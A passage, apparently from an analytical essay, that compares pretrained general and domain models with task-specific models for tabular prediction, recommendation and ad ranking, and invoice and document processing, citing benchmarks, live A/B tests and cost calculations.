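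A language model can also take a table as input, but only as text. A table with 10,000 rows and 20 columns has 200,000 cells, or 600,000 tokens at three tokens per cell. The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need about 40 seconds on one accelerator to process them. TabPFN-3 has about 53 million parameters and reduces the same table to 10,000 compressed rows. It was also trained on millions of table-prediction tasks, whereas a language model is trained mostly to predict text.

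The language model has an advantage because it can use the meaning of the columns, while the standard TabPFN uses only the values in the table. For example, the language model would predict a higher risk of default for a borrower with missed payments, even if it had no past loans to learn from.

### From the trees' victories to TabArena

Two papers from 2022 argued for trees over deep learning: *Tabular data: Deep learning is not all you need* and *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* According to Baesens and colleagues, such work found that trees are more accurate, often with less computing and tuning.

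*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) later checked which of the datasets in those papers represented real prediction problems on tables. Only 1 of 11 in the former and 12 of 47 in the latter met its criteria. It examined 1,053 datasets across 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, too few rows, or data that came from images. The early evidence for trees was therefore weaker than it looked, though they might well have won on better datasets too.

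TabArena's creators work at Amazon Web Services, several universities and Prior Labs, and some of them also built models in the comparison. They tested 16 models and tried up to 201 settings for each. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model with a lead of $d$ points should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of comparisons, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

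CatBoost ranked first when each model used its single best setting, but neural networks moved ahead when Erickson and colleagues combined several tuned versions of each model. The second version of TabPFN clearly won on the 33 datasets small enough for it, those with at most 10,000 training rows. A mixture of all the model types beat every individual type, so the researchers called the contest between trees and neural networks a false dichotomy.

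Prior Labs has since raised the size limit a hundredfold. These are the company's own figures:

| Version | Released | Largest recommended table (rows × columns) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 × 100 |
| TabPFN-2 | January 2025 | 10,000 × 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 × 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 × 200, or 100,000 × 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 × 6,000 |

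Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-2.5 matched ensembles tuned for four hours, and that TabPFN-3 beat all other models on TabArena in a single pass. In the company's *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest version of the new model ranks first of 89 entries. The main competition on this benchmark is now among foundation models. That version won 96% of its comparisons with the best conventional model, a neural network called RealMLP, but only 57% of those with TabFM, a tabular foundation model from Google Research.

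### Large tables and later data

TabArena splits rows at random, so a model may train on loans made after the ones it has to predict. Whether this matters depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of an investigator searching past payments for fraud, who can fairly test a model on a random split. A bank that wants to block new fraud has to test the model on payments made after those it trained on.

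The paper introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets chosen from 1,128. Some datasets are split into training and test data at random, some by time, and others by group, so that the test rows come from a hospital, country or customer missing from the training data. Foundation models were significantly better than everything else on 50% of the datasets, matched the best conventional model on another 20%, and clearly lost on the remaining 42 datasets.

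The foundation models did worse on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and on datasets split by group. Splits by time had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for size. The models had seemed weak on later data because 57% of the time-split datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. But only 22 datasets were that large, so these percentages imply about 21 time-split datasets. About nine of those were smaller, which is too few to show that foundation models cope well with drift.

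*Beyond IID* also found that TabPFN-3 fell far behind on the 22 large datasets. A month earlier, Prior Labs had reported that the model beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. The column limit may explain part of the disagreement. Several of the paper's authors work for Prior Labs, and two helped build TabPFN-3, which makes their unfavorable result more credible.

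TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena in September. Ensembles of tuned neural networks still did best on the large, grouped and time-split datasets. When Prior Labs excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on grouped and time-split data. For some grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models a group identifier that the benchmark normally removes.

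Rankings change quickly. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported that Kumo-Tabular ranked first on BeyondArena's random-split datasets, 58 Elo points ahead of Seldon. That lead means winning about 58% of comparisons between the two.

A company also can't tell from a leaderboard which model to use for its own table. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested whether hundreds of dataset properties, including size, missing values and correlations between columns, could predict whether a foundation model or a conventional one would win on TabArena. None predicted the winner on a new dataset better than always choosing the type that wins more often. With only 51 datasets, they could have missed a real pattern, but for now a company has to try both types.

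### A test on credit risk

Baesens and colleagues, most of them university researchers, ran the most detailed comparison for a single business use. They declare no conflicts of interest. They used 14 datasets to test predictions of whether a borrower would default, and seven to test predictions of what share of a defaulted loan the lender would lose. They tuned the conventional models with 20 trials per split but did not tune the foundation models.

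| Task | Measure | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Datasets on which TabPFN-3 did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | ROC-AUC | 0.764 | 0.750 | 13 of 14 |
| Loss after default | $R^2$ (share of variation explained) | 0.537 | 0.487 | 6 of 7 |

TabPFN-3's lead in predicting defaults is small. A statistical test gave a 43% probability that it and CatBoost were practically equivalent, meaning their scores were within 0.01 of each other.

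TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was larger when data were scarce. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677, but with 30,000 loans they scored 0.763 and 0.754. CatBoost won only on a default dataset with 307,511 loans and on the largest of the loss datasets. TabPFN-3's lead also grew, from about 0.012 to 0.035, when the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted. Pretraining therefore seems most useful for new products with little data and for loans that rarely default.

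The researchers' data preparation may have put CatBoost at a disadvantage. When a table had more than 99 usable columns, they replaced the columns with at most 99 weighted combinations of them. This blurs thresholds such as "30 days overdue", which trees are good at finding. Up to five of the 21 datasets were wide enough for this. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost by 50% and 16% in relative terms on the two widest loss datasets, but these were also the smallest datasets, so either replacing the columns or having few rows could explain the gap. All the splits were random, so the study doesn't show how the models would do on next year's borrowers.

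TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 default datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. If a bank has lent \$1 billion and loses half of every loan that defaults, an error of that size would understate its expected losses by \$7 million. CatBoost's estimates were 1.3 points too high on average, while logistic regression, the traditional method, was almost exactly right. The bias matters little if the bank only wants to rank applicants. To set reserves and capital, the bank would have to recalibrate the predictions to match observed default rates, which is already common in risk management.

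### Using a tabular foundation model in production

A mortgage lender with 30,000 past loans is well within the row limit, but Stripe, at about 50,000 payments a minute, would fill a million-row table in 20 minutes. A payments company could keep every known fraud and a sample of the legitimate payments, then adjust the predicted probabilities to account for the sampling, but it would lose most of the useful information in its customers' histories.

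Foundation models also need more computing power to make predictions. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) found that the fastest foundation model tested, TabICLv2 from the French research institute Inria, took 151 milliseconds per batch on a data-center GPU, while CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds on a single processor core. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) likewise found that XGBoost was best at the smallest computing budgets and foundation models were best at larger ones. A lender with 10,000 applications a day could ignore the difference, because one GPU would finish in about 25 minutes even if each application needed its own 151-millisecond pass.

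TabPFN can answer faster by processing the past rows once and storing the result. TabPFN-3 averages eight versions of each prediction by default, and with a million rows it stores about 7 gigabytes for each version, or 56 gigabytes in all. A GPU that reads 3 terabytes a second would need about 19 milliseconds just to read that data once. That might fit within a payment's time limit, but it occupies an expensive chip for a job that boosted trees can do on an ordinary processor.

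Distillation is an option that takes less compute. Tanna and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs used TabICLv2 to label training rows and then trained XGBoost on those labels. TabICLv2 would have repeated the known label for any row already in its context, so they divided the data into five parts and labeled each part using only the other four. The resulting trees made predictions in 1.9 milliseconds and had an average ROC-AUC of 0.882 on 153 datasets, compared with 0.908 for TabICLv2 and 0.876 for CatBoost. They therefore kept only about a fifth of TabICLv2's lead over CatBoost. The abstract describes the CatBoost model as tuned, but the researchers used the same settings for every dataset, and tuning it for each one might have closed the gap with the distilled trees.

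Tabular foundation models are easier to update than boosted trees. When fraud patterns or borrowers change, a company can replace the old example rows with recent ones instead of fitting a new model. It still has to wait for the outcomes of those recent cases and test the predictions.

Switching from boosted trees to TabPFN does not make decisions easier to explain. A US lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, and both kinds of model need extra software to estimate how much each column contributed. Prior Labs reports that storing the processed rows makes one such tool up to 120 times faster. Baesens and colleagues raise the harder problem of whether the explanations stay stable when the rows in the context change. If a lender adds last month's loans to the context, identical applicants could get different reasons a day apart, even though nobody has retrained the model.

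Switching has other drawbacks. TabPFN-3's license permits research and internal evaluation, and Prior Labs sells its more capable versions through an online service and enterprise contracts. A bank that adopts one depends on the supplier's prices and release schedule. Prior Labs released three major versions between November 2025 and September 2026, and a bank would have to validate each one it used. Erickson and colleagues think companies have stayed with trees mainly because tree software is better written and maintained than neural network software.

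Evidence of everyday business use is much weaker than the benchmark results. Prior Labs counts more than 200 published applications of TabPFN and over three million downloads, but downloads include trials and automated installations. The benchmarks and the credit study use stored data, unlike Ant's randomized test, in which competing models made decisions on live payments.

### One model for many tables

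A tabular foundation model is a domain model for tables. The same model can predict loan defaults, late invoices and machine failures, but it can't write a refusal letter or answer a customer's question. For tables of up to about 100,000 rows, the benchmarks suggest that one such model could replace many task models. In production, task models probably still make most of these predictions. They remain more accurate on very large tables and cost less to run where predictions must be fast. TabArena, BeyondArena and the credit study did not test a chatbot, so they don't show how well a general model would do.

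These results fit Barnett's account better than Drexler's. Banks that once trained separate models could all use the same pretrained model from one of a few suppliers and provide only their own rows. They would then share its flaws, as Barnett expected. If many banks adopted TabPFN-3 without recalibrating it, they would probably all underestimate their losses at the same time.

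## Recommendation and ad ranking

A video app has a fraction of a second to choose a few items from as many as a billion. Companies usually do this with a chain of task models, called a ranking cascade, in which each model passes a shorter list to the next. Since 2024, several companies have merged parts of the cascade into large models of their users' behavior. These are domain models, so their success is weak evidence about whether a general model could do the same job.

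### One request through a cascade

ByteDance's *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes the cascade in the company's online shopping business. Retrieval picks thousands of candidates from a very large catalog, and a small pre-ranking model cuts these to hundreds. The fine-ranking model then orders them using more detailed information, such as how often the user has bought similar products. Many systems add a re-ranking step that adjusts the list as a whole, for example to avoid five nearly identical videos in a row. If the page has ad slots, an auction decides which ads fill them.

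A cascade saves computation because few items reach the most compute-intensive model. ByteDance's old pre-ranker used 4 billion operations to score thousands of candidates, and its fine-ranker used 69 billion to score hundreds. If the fine-ranker scored 300 products, it used about 230 million operations on each. At that rate, one accelerator from the earlier cost example would need about 13 minutes to score a billion products. But later stages can't recover a product dropped early, even if the fine-ranker would have ranked it first. The stages also repeat work because each processes the same user history.

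Most of these models store information about users and items in embedding tables. Each user or item has one row of numbers, which the model learns during training. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard approach, in which the model looks up the user's row and the item's row and computes a score from them. A simple way to do this is to multiply the matching entries and add the results. If a user's row is (2, 1), a cooking video with the row (1.5, 0.2) scores 3.2, and a football video with the row (−0.5, 1) scores 0. Real rows are longer. With 64 numbers of two bytes each, a table for a billion videos takes up 128 gigabytes. A new video's row is of little use until enough people have watched the video.

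### What an ad is worth

An ad system can't simply show the ad that people are most likely to click on, because advertisers offer different amounts and pay for different actions. It therefore multiplies each bid by the predicted probability of the action the advertiser pays for:

$$\text{score}=1000\times\text{bid}\times P(\text{action})$$

The result is the expected value of showing the ad 1,000 times.

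| Ad | Bid | Predicted click rate | Predicted purchases per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | \$20 per purchase | 2% | 5% | \$20 |
| Game | \$2 per click | 1.5% | not needed | \$30 |
| Mattress | \$60 per purchase | 1% | 2% | \$12 |

The game wins, although people are more likely to click on the shoes. In a simple second-price auction, the game's maker pays just enough to beat the shoes, which is \$1.33 per click instead of \$2. Real auctions use more complicated pricing rules and often take ad quality into account.

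The predicted click probabilities have to be accurate. If people actually click on the game only 0.9% of the time, 1,000 showings are worth \$18 and the system has picked the wrong ad. A chatbot might correctly guess that the shoes are more appealing, but the auction also requires an estimate of how much more appealing they are.

### Items as short codes

Kuaishou's models use generative recommendation, in which a transformer generates the next item much as a language model generates the next word. A vocabulary of a billion videos would be too large, so engineers give each video a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes. Similar videos have IDs that start with the same codes.

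The method comes mainly from TIGER, a 2023 system that introduced hierarchical semantic IDs, and HSTU, which Meta researchers presented in 2024. HSTU treats recommendation as sequential transduction, the conversion of one sequence into another. Older rankers learned from separate records of whether a user clicked on an item, while HSTU processes a user's actions in order. *OneTrans-V2* notes that HSTU can reuse the processed history for many candidates.

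*OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou's generative model, OneRec, represents videos as codes. A pretrained vision-language model processes each video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames. Further training moves the embeddings of videos that appeal to the same users closer together. Three rounds of clustering then turn each embedding into codes, with each round encoding what the previous one left over.

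Suppose the embedding is a single number, 7.3. The first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest entry is 5, the second in the list, which leaves 2.3. The second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2. The closest entry is 2, the third in the list, which leaves 0.3. If the third entry of the last codebook is 0.3, the video's semantic ID is (2, 3, 3). OneRec's codebooks have up to 32,768 entries each, and each entry is a long list of numbers.

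A transformer processes the user's history $H$ and generates the three codes in turn:

$$P(s_1,s_2,s_3\mid H)=P(s_1\mid H)\,P(s_2\mid H,s_1)\,P(s_3\mid H,s_1,s_2)$$

If the three probabilities are 20%, 10% and 5%, the model gives that video a probability of 0.1%. A new video can get a reasonable probability immediately because it shares codes with older ones.

Codebooks of 8,192 entries allow about 550 billion combinations of codes, so with a billion videos, more than 99% of combinations don't match any video. When Kuaishou's engineers used reinforcement learning to steer OneRec towards videos that users would like, over half of its output no longer matched real videos. Adding a reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%.

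*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of retrieving 512 candidates from 25 million videos on a Kuaishou dataset. HSTU combined with a nearest-neighbor search found 3.4% of the videos that the platform later showed the users, TIGER found 13.8%, and OneRec found 15.4%. The comparison may favor generative models if a similar model had helped choose which videos to show.

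### Four live tests

Offline tests can't show how users react to items that the old system would never have shown them. Kuaishou, ByteDance and Tencent have all published A/B tests, but their control groups differ. *OneRanker* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's test of ads in the video feed of Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat.

| System | What it replaced | Control group | Main result |
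|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec (Kuaishou) | Cached recommendations, about a quarter of requests | The existing cascade with its cache | Time in the app up 0.54% and 1.24% in two apps |
| OneTrans-V2 (ByteDance) | Retrieval, pre-ranking and fine ranking | Three separate models | Sales value per user up 9.74% |
| OneRanker (Tencent) | Retrieval and pre-ranking | A generative retriever with a separate pre-ranker | Sales value from most ads up 0.35% to 1.34% |
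| Multi-Decoder OneRec (Kwai Brazil) | Generative retrieval | OneRec with a single decoder | Time in the app up 0.37% |

OneRec goes furthest towards replacing the cascade, but it still needs a ranking model. In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, the generator alone roughly matched the old cascade on time spent in the app, while likes fell by 2% or more. The published gains appeared when a second model, the reward model, chose among the generated videos. Like a fine-ranker, this model predicts whether a user will watch, like or comment.

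The comparison with the control group also overstates OneRec's benefit. At busy times, Kuaishou saves computing by showing users unused recommendations from an earlier set. OneRec generated new recommendations for those requests, which accounted for part of its gain. Kuaishou also ran a group in which the old cascade generated new recommendations for every request. Against that group, OneRec's gains were only 0.20% and 0.55%. The 0.20% gain is about seven seconds for someone who spends an hour a day in the main app.

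Zhou and colleagues put OneRec's running cost at 10.6% of a traditional pipeline's. The traditional pipeline spent over half of its serving resources on communication and storage, and its ranking models used only 11.2% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate, compared with 28.8% for OneRec. However, a cached answer costs less than running the full cascade, so Kuaishou probably saved less than 89% on the requests OneRec took over. OneRec did better in Kuaishou's local services business, where it raised sales value by 21% in a test and then took over all requests.

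OneTrans-V2 keeps the three stages but runs them on one transformer. It processes the user's history once, and each stage adds its own information about the candidates. Pre-ranking uses one token per product, while fine ranking uses several. During training, the pre-ranking task learns from the fine-ranking task so that pre-ranking discards fewer good products. ByteDance split its traffic evenly between this model and the old cascade.

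The 9.74% gain came partly from more computation. The new model uses 662 billion operations per request, compared with 275 billion for the three old models combined. Its first generated code sequence matched the product the user later chose 9.2% of the time, up from 5.5%, a relative gain of 69%. When ByteDance kept the design and size the same, joint training improved this measure by only 15% over separate training. A smaller version that used slightly less computation than the three old models still beat them at every stage offline, but ByteDance didn't report a live test of it.

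The new system also handles 3.2 times as many requests on the same hardware, mostly because of better software. Before the software improvements, its fine-ranking stage ran at 0.58 times the speed of the old one. Faster GPU routines and 8-bit arithmetic raised that to 2.16 times. Sharing the user's history among stages added a factor of 1.53 across the cascade. Without the software work, the new system would have run at roughly 0.9 times the speed of the old one, even with sharing. Some of the same software might also have sped up the three separate models.

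ByteDance also merged separate retrieval models for sales, new interests and ads into one. Before it generates a product's codes, the model predicts what kind of interaction is coming, such as an expensive purchase or a sponsored item. Managers can adjust the weight of each kind without retraining. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability to an expensive purchase, and they double its weight. The probability becomes 0.2/1.1, or 18%. In a live test of the whole system, a strong adjustment towards expensive purchases, combined with one towards purchases in general, raised sales value by 3.0% but reduced the number of orders by 9.4%.

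Tencent's result is less certain. The gain in its main measure, sales from ads optimized for clicks or purchases, shrank from 1.34% to 0.35% as the test grew from 5% to 80% of traffic. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.35% gain is 0.02% to 0.68%. After the full rollout, the gain was about 2% compared with 5% of traffic on the old system. Sun and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to the way traffic was covered. Total sales value rose significantly only in the 20% phase. "Costs", apparently the amount advertisers spent, rose in all three phases. A separate fine-ranker still makes the final selection.

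Kuaishou's newer test, in the Brazilian version of its app, also keeps ranking and re-ranking models to process the candidates from generative retrieval, which supplies 57% of the videos shown. Engineers had found that a single decoder, the part of the model that generates the codes, did a poor job of balancing watch time, sharing and the promotion of new videos. They added a small set of parameters for each goal, in effect creating several decoders, and gave each decoder a quota of candidates. In an offline version without coordination between the decoders, the 512 places held only 208 different videos on average, because the decoders often produced the same ones.

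The extra decoders increased parameters by 20% and computation at inference by 123%. Kuaishou accepted these increases in exchange for better results, which is some support for Drexler's claim that specialization is worthwhile. But the specialized parts share one model and one development team, whereas Drexler expected separately developed services.

### Meta's central ads model

Meta introduced its Generative Ads Model, GEM, in November 2025. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version from October 2026. Previously, each surface (a place where ads appear, such as Instagram or Reels) and each advertising goal had its own prediction system. GEM now learns from all of them together and predicts both clicks and conversions.

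In August 2026, Meta reported that GEM had trillions of parameters in embedding tables and billions in the rest of the network. Meta trained it on several thousand GPUs and had quadrupled the training compute in a year. Zhang and colleagues mentioned only about 1,000 GPUs in their October paper, perhaps because they described a different version or training run.

The scale resembles that of a language model, but the data are different. Some users have a few hundred recorded actions and others have tens of thousands. Padding all histories to the same length would waste up to half of the computation, so Meta wrote software that handles different lengths directly. Comparing every pair of actions in a history of 10,000 would take 100 million comparisons, so GEM divides the history into blocks of 64 and compares actions only within a block, which takes about 640,000. Meta reports no loss of quality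 from this change.

GEM is too expensive and slow to score every ad in real time, so Meta uses it to improve smaller models that can. One method is distillation. Suppose 3% of people click on a certain kind of ad. Each training record contains only a click or no click, and a small model needs many records to learn the rate. GEM can supply an estimate close to 3% for every record, which gives the small model more information per record.

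A newer method, LoopFM, passes on GEM's internal representations, including what it has extracted from a user's history. Li and colleagues say that this doubles the amount of transfer without adding computation or delay. Meta also computes some of GEM's results in advance. *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that hundreds of smaller models still serve the ads. Much of the learning now happens in GEM, but the smaller models still make the predictions that users receive. The arrangement resembles Barnett's economy of a few expensive base models, except that the base model is specialized for ads rather than general-purpose.

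Meta credits GEM with 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click-through rate. It separately lists conversion gains among "targeted users" of 5.8% on Facebook, 4.1% on Instagram and 1.6% for purchases on other websites. Rijo points out that in its announcement Meta doesn't give the baseline or the period for the main figures, or say whether they come from live tests. The announcement also has no explanation of how the two sets of figures relate.

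The figures are at least compatible with Meta's earlier claims. In July 2025 the company reported that a new ads model had raised conversions by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook in one quarter. Gains of about 4.4% a quarter would compound to 18.9% in a year. But advertisers can't confirm the gains from their own accounts, because they can't run the same campaign on Meta without GEM. More recorded conversions also don't prove that the ads caused more purchases, since some customers would have bought anyway. An outside auditor could settle much of this by comparing random groups of users with and without GEM, including people who see no ads for a given product.

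### Transformers without a language model

Meta calls GEM "LLM-inspired", and several of these systems use transformers, the same network design as chatbots. A transformer is only a way of processing sequences, so a model that uses one can still be specialized. *OneRank* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that ranks products for the shopping company Shopee. The model takes a list of past interactions and candidate products and outputs scores for actions such as clicks, so it is as specialized as the ranker it would replace.

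Merging models is a separate step from adopting transformers. OneTrans-V2 replaces three task-specific transformers with a single domain model. The new model covers more of ByteDance's ranking work but is trained on the same kind of private data. Its semantic IDs are also private, so a general model can't match these codes to products unless it is trained on them.

Hou and colleagues distinguish such large recommendation models from systems built on pretrained language models, which turn a user's history into text and generate recommendations as text. These systems can use information from outside the company's logs. For example, one might connect two films by the same director before anyone has watched both. LinkedIn's job-search ranker, a task model built from a pretrained language model, is already in production. Job postings are long texts, so the model can match a nurse with a suitable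 vacancy that nobody has clicked on yet.

General models have a smaller role in video and shopping feeds. OneRec uses a pretrained vision-language model to prepare its semantic IDs, but Kuaishou reported in 2025 that it had not yet integrated the recommender itself with a language model. ByteDance tested adding embeddings of product content, such as text and images, to its fine-ranker. The embeddings reduced ROC-AUC for clicks by 0.05% in a small ranker but increased it by 0.21% in the full-size one, perhaps because only a large model can learn to relate product content to what users do.

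## Text and document processing

Software that reads invoices used to be a chain of models, each built for one task. A single general model can now do most of that work from a written instruction. General models have replaced specialized ones more widely in document processing than in fraud detection or ad ranking, although small models built for documents are still competitive.

### Two ways to read an invoice

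An older invoice system works in five steps:

1. Scanning software straightens the image and removes specks.
2. A text-recognition (OCR) model turns the image into characters, each with a position and a confidence score.
3. A layout model marks the columns, headings and tables.
4. An extraction model or a template for each supplier decides which date is the due date and which number is the total.
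5. Hand-written rules check that the line items add up and that the supplier exists.

Mistakes accumulate along the chain. If recognition, layout and extraction each handle 97% of fields correctly, and their errors are independent, only 91% of fields come out right. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) points out that a language model given the recognized text inherits the OCR errors, while a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, avoids them by reading the page directly. A company using a multimodal model sends it the image with a list of fields and a required output format, usually JSON, a standard way of writing labeled values.

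*Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general models on invoices and receipts without giving them any training examples. Each model read either the image or text that the conversion program Docling had extracted. The table shows the share of fields that two of Google's models got exactly right.

| Documents | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | Gemma 3 4B, image | Gemma 3 4B, text |
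|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean synthetic invoices | 96.5% | 85.1% | 45.7% | 84.6% |
| Scanned invoices | 92.7% | 63.9% | 76.0% | 55.4% |
| Scanned receipts | 87.5% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 36.7% |

On clean invoices, almost every model scored about 85% from the converted text, so the conversion step limited accuracy. The smallest model still needed that step. The study didn't test an extraction model trained on invoices, so it doesn't show how a well-maintained older system would have done. Even the best result, 92.7% per field on scanned invoices, would leave a clerk with many corrections. Each invoice has seven fields, so only about 59% of invoices would be entirely correct if errors were independent.

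The models often misread bank account numbers (IBANs), for example by confusing a zero with the letter O. A rule can catch many of these errors because an IBAN contains check digits. Invented values are harder to catch. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) lists filling in missing or implied fields as a strength of Gemini. But if an invoice has no due date and the model supplies one 30 days after the invoice date, the result looks valid and passes every rule. The company should therefore instruct the model to leave missing fields empty, and should test whether it does so on invoices with missing fields.

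The company also loses the confidence scores it used to decide which fields a person should check. Valdes Gonzalez notes in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) that rented language models typically return either only an answer or scores that aren't comparable between versions, and that a provider can change the model's behavior. A company can run two models and send their disagreements to a clerk, but this costs more and misses any error the models share. To catch changes between versions, it can keep a few thousand checked invoices and run them through each new version before switching.

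### Small classifiers against prompted models

Sorting text into fixed categories is simpler, and direct comparisons that include costs are available. Valdes Gonzalez compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fine-tuned encoders, which are small models from the BERT family that read a text and return a probability for each category. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that a model finds. The table shows the best encoder and best prompted model on each dataset, with the cost per million texts at January 2026 prices. The last two Claude costs are calculated from token counts.

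| Dataset | Training examples | Encoder F1 | Encoder cost | Claude F1 | Claude cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 2 classes | 25,000 | 94.8% | \$33 | 96.5% | \$2,120 |
| SST-2 review phrases, 2 classes | 47,144 | 94.4% | \$8 | 94.4% | \$600 |
| AG News topics, 4 classes | 120,000 | 94.6% | \$10 | 91.4% | about \$440 |
| DBPedia entries, 14 classes | 560,000 | 99.4% | \$7 | 98.8% | about \$750 |

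Claude did best where the categories need no explanation, such as whether a film review is favorable. News topics are less clear. A story about a chipmaker's profits could be business or technology, and an encoder learns how this dataset labels such stories from 120,000 examples, while a short prompt doesn't include that information. Newer general models are probably more accurate than these two, but they would face the same ambiguity.

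*Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) describes sorting survey responses into 16 classes at Walmart. A fine-tuned encoder reached an F1 of 96% and took 12 minutes for 10,000 responses. GPT-3.5, already very old when the paper came out, reached 83% and took six hours. Combining the two gave an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of GPT-3.5's inference cost.

Prompted models have done worse at entity extraction, or finding names, drugs or diagnoses in a text. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), two fine-tuned BERT models had F1 scores of about 0.84, counting near matches, and all nine of the main language models scored lower before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the eight larger ones beat one of the BERT models by 0.05 to 0.08. The general models could do the task but needed examples of what the hospital's annotators wanted. *NER-D* (2026) found average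 zero-shot scores of 0.43 to 0.51 on German text, counting exact matches. Both papers tested open or small models, so frontier models might do considerably better.

A few examples in the prompt can be enough for a general model to overtake a specialized one. For recognizing names of rare diseases, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports scores of 0.704 for a BERT model pretrained on clinical text and 0.702 for GPT-4o-mini without examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.776 with a few examples and 0.837 after fine-tuning.

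### When a small model pays for itself

A small classifier has an upfront cost, while a prompted model costs more per request. If a company needs $n$ new labels at \$1 each and \$10,000 of engineering time, the small model pays for itself after

$$N=\frac{10{,}000+n}{c_G-c_S}$$

requests, where $c_G$ and $c_S$ are the costs per request of the general and the small model. The table uses the SST-2 costs of \$600 and \$8 per million. The last column assumes the general model's price falls 13-fold, Epoch AI's estimate for one year.

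| New labels needed | Break-even at January 2026 prices | Break-even after a 13-fold price cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 million requests | 260 million |
| 5,000 | 25 million | 390 million |
| 50,000 | 101 million | 1.6 billion |

A shop that needs 5,000 labels and receives 20,000 customer messages a day would take three and a half years to break even on a specialized model at the old prices and more than 50 years at the new ones, so the general model is the better choice. A social network that checks 100 million posts a day would break even in six hours at the old prices and four days at the new ones. Using a language model to produce the labels would lower the upfront cost, but the engineering time alone would still be too expensive for the shop.

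This calculation assumes the two models are equally accurate. With only 200 labels, a small classifier might be too inaccurate to use at any price. Differences in accuracy can also matter more than running costs. On IMDB, Claude without examples in its prompt cost \$1,142 more per million reviews than the best encoder and made about 16,000 fewer mistakes, so it was worth the extra money if a mistake cost more than 7 cents. After a 13-fold price cut, the threshold would be below half a cent. On AG News, the encoder was both cheaper and more accurate.

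### Document parsing

Document parsing converts a whole page into structured text, keeping its tables, formulas and reading order intact. Several companies have built models with around a billion parameters just for this. Alibaba's *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compares some of them with general models, including the company's own Qwen3.8-Max. The OmniDocBench benchmark consists of varied but mostly clean pages. PureDocBench includes a clean, a digitally degraded and a photographed version of every page, and MDPBench covers 17 language categories.

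| Model | Kind | OmniDocBench v1.6 | PureDocBench | MDPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvisOCR3, 0.8 billion parameters | Document model | 96.7 | 82.3 | 88.8 |
| OvisOCR2, 0.8 billion | Document model | 96.6 | 75.1 | 69.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, 0.9 billion | Document model | 96.3 | 65.4 | 78.9 |
| GLM-OCR, 0.9 billion | Document model | 95.2 | 63.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General model | 93.7 | 80.6 | 86.4 |

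Three of the four document models beat Qwen3.8-Max on OmniDocBench but lost badly on the other two benchmarks. The likely reason, according to *FinixDoc* (2026), is that OmniDocBench's clean pages closely match what mature document systems were designed for. The fourth model, OvisOCR3, leads Qwen3.8-Max on all three, so a small model can handle bad photographs and many languages if its developers train it on them. Scores from different reports can't be compared directly. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives another small model, MonkeyOCRv2, 85.8 on PureDocBench, while Alibaba's report gives it 64.9.

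Alibaba built OvisOCR3, a domain model for documents, from a small general model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The company continued pretraining that model on document data, then distilled five larger models into it, each an expert in one kind of document task. This is Barnett's pattern of adapting a shared base, though with much more training than "adapting" suggests.

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on 4,317 pages and penalized errors according to how much harm they could do. In one example, a specialized parser from Mistral invented a table of percentages. Its output scored 98.6 on an older metric, the same as a correct output, but 58.7 on the new one. Specialized models that generate text the way language models do can therefore also invent content.

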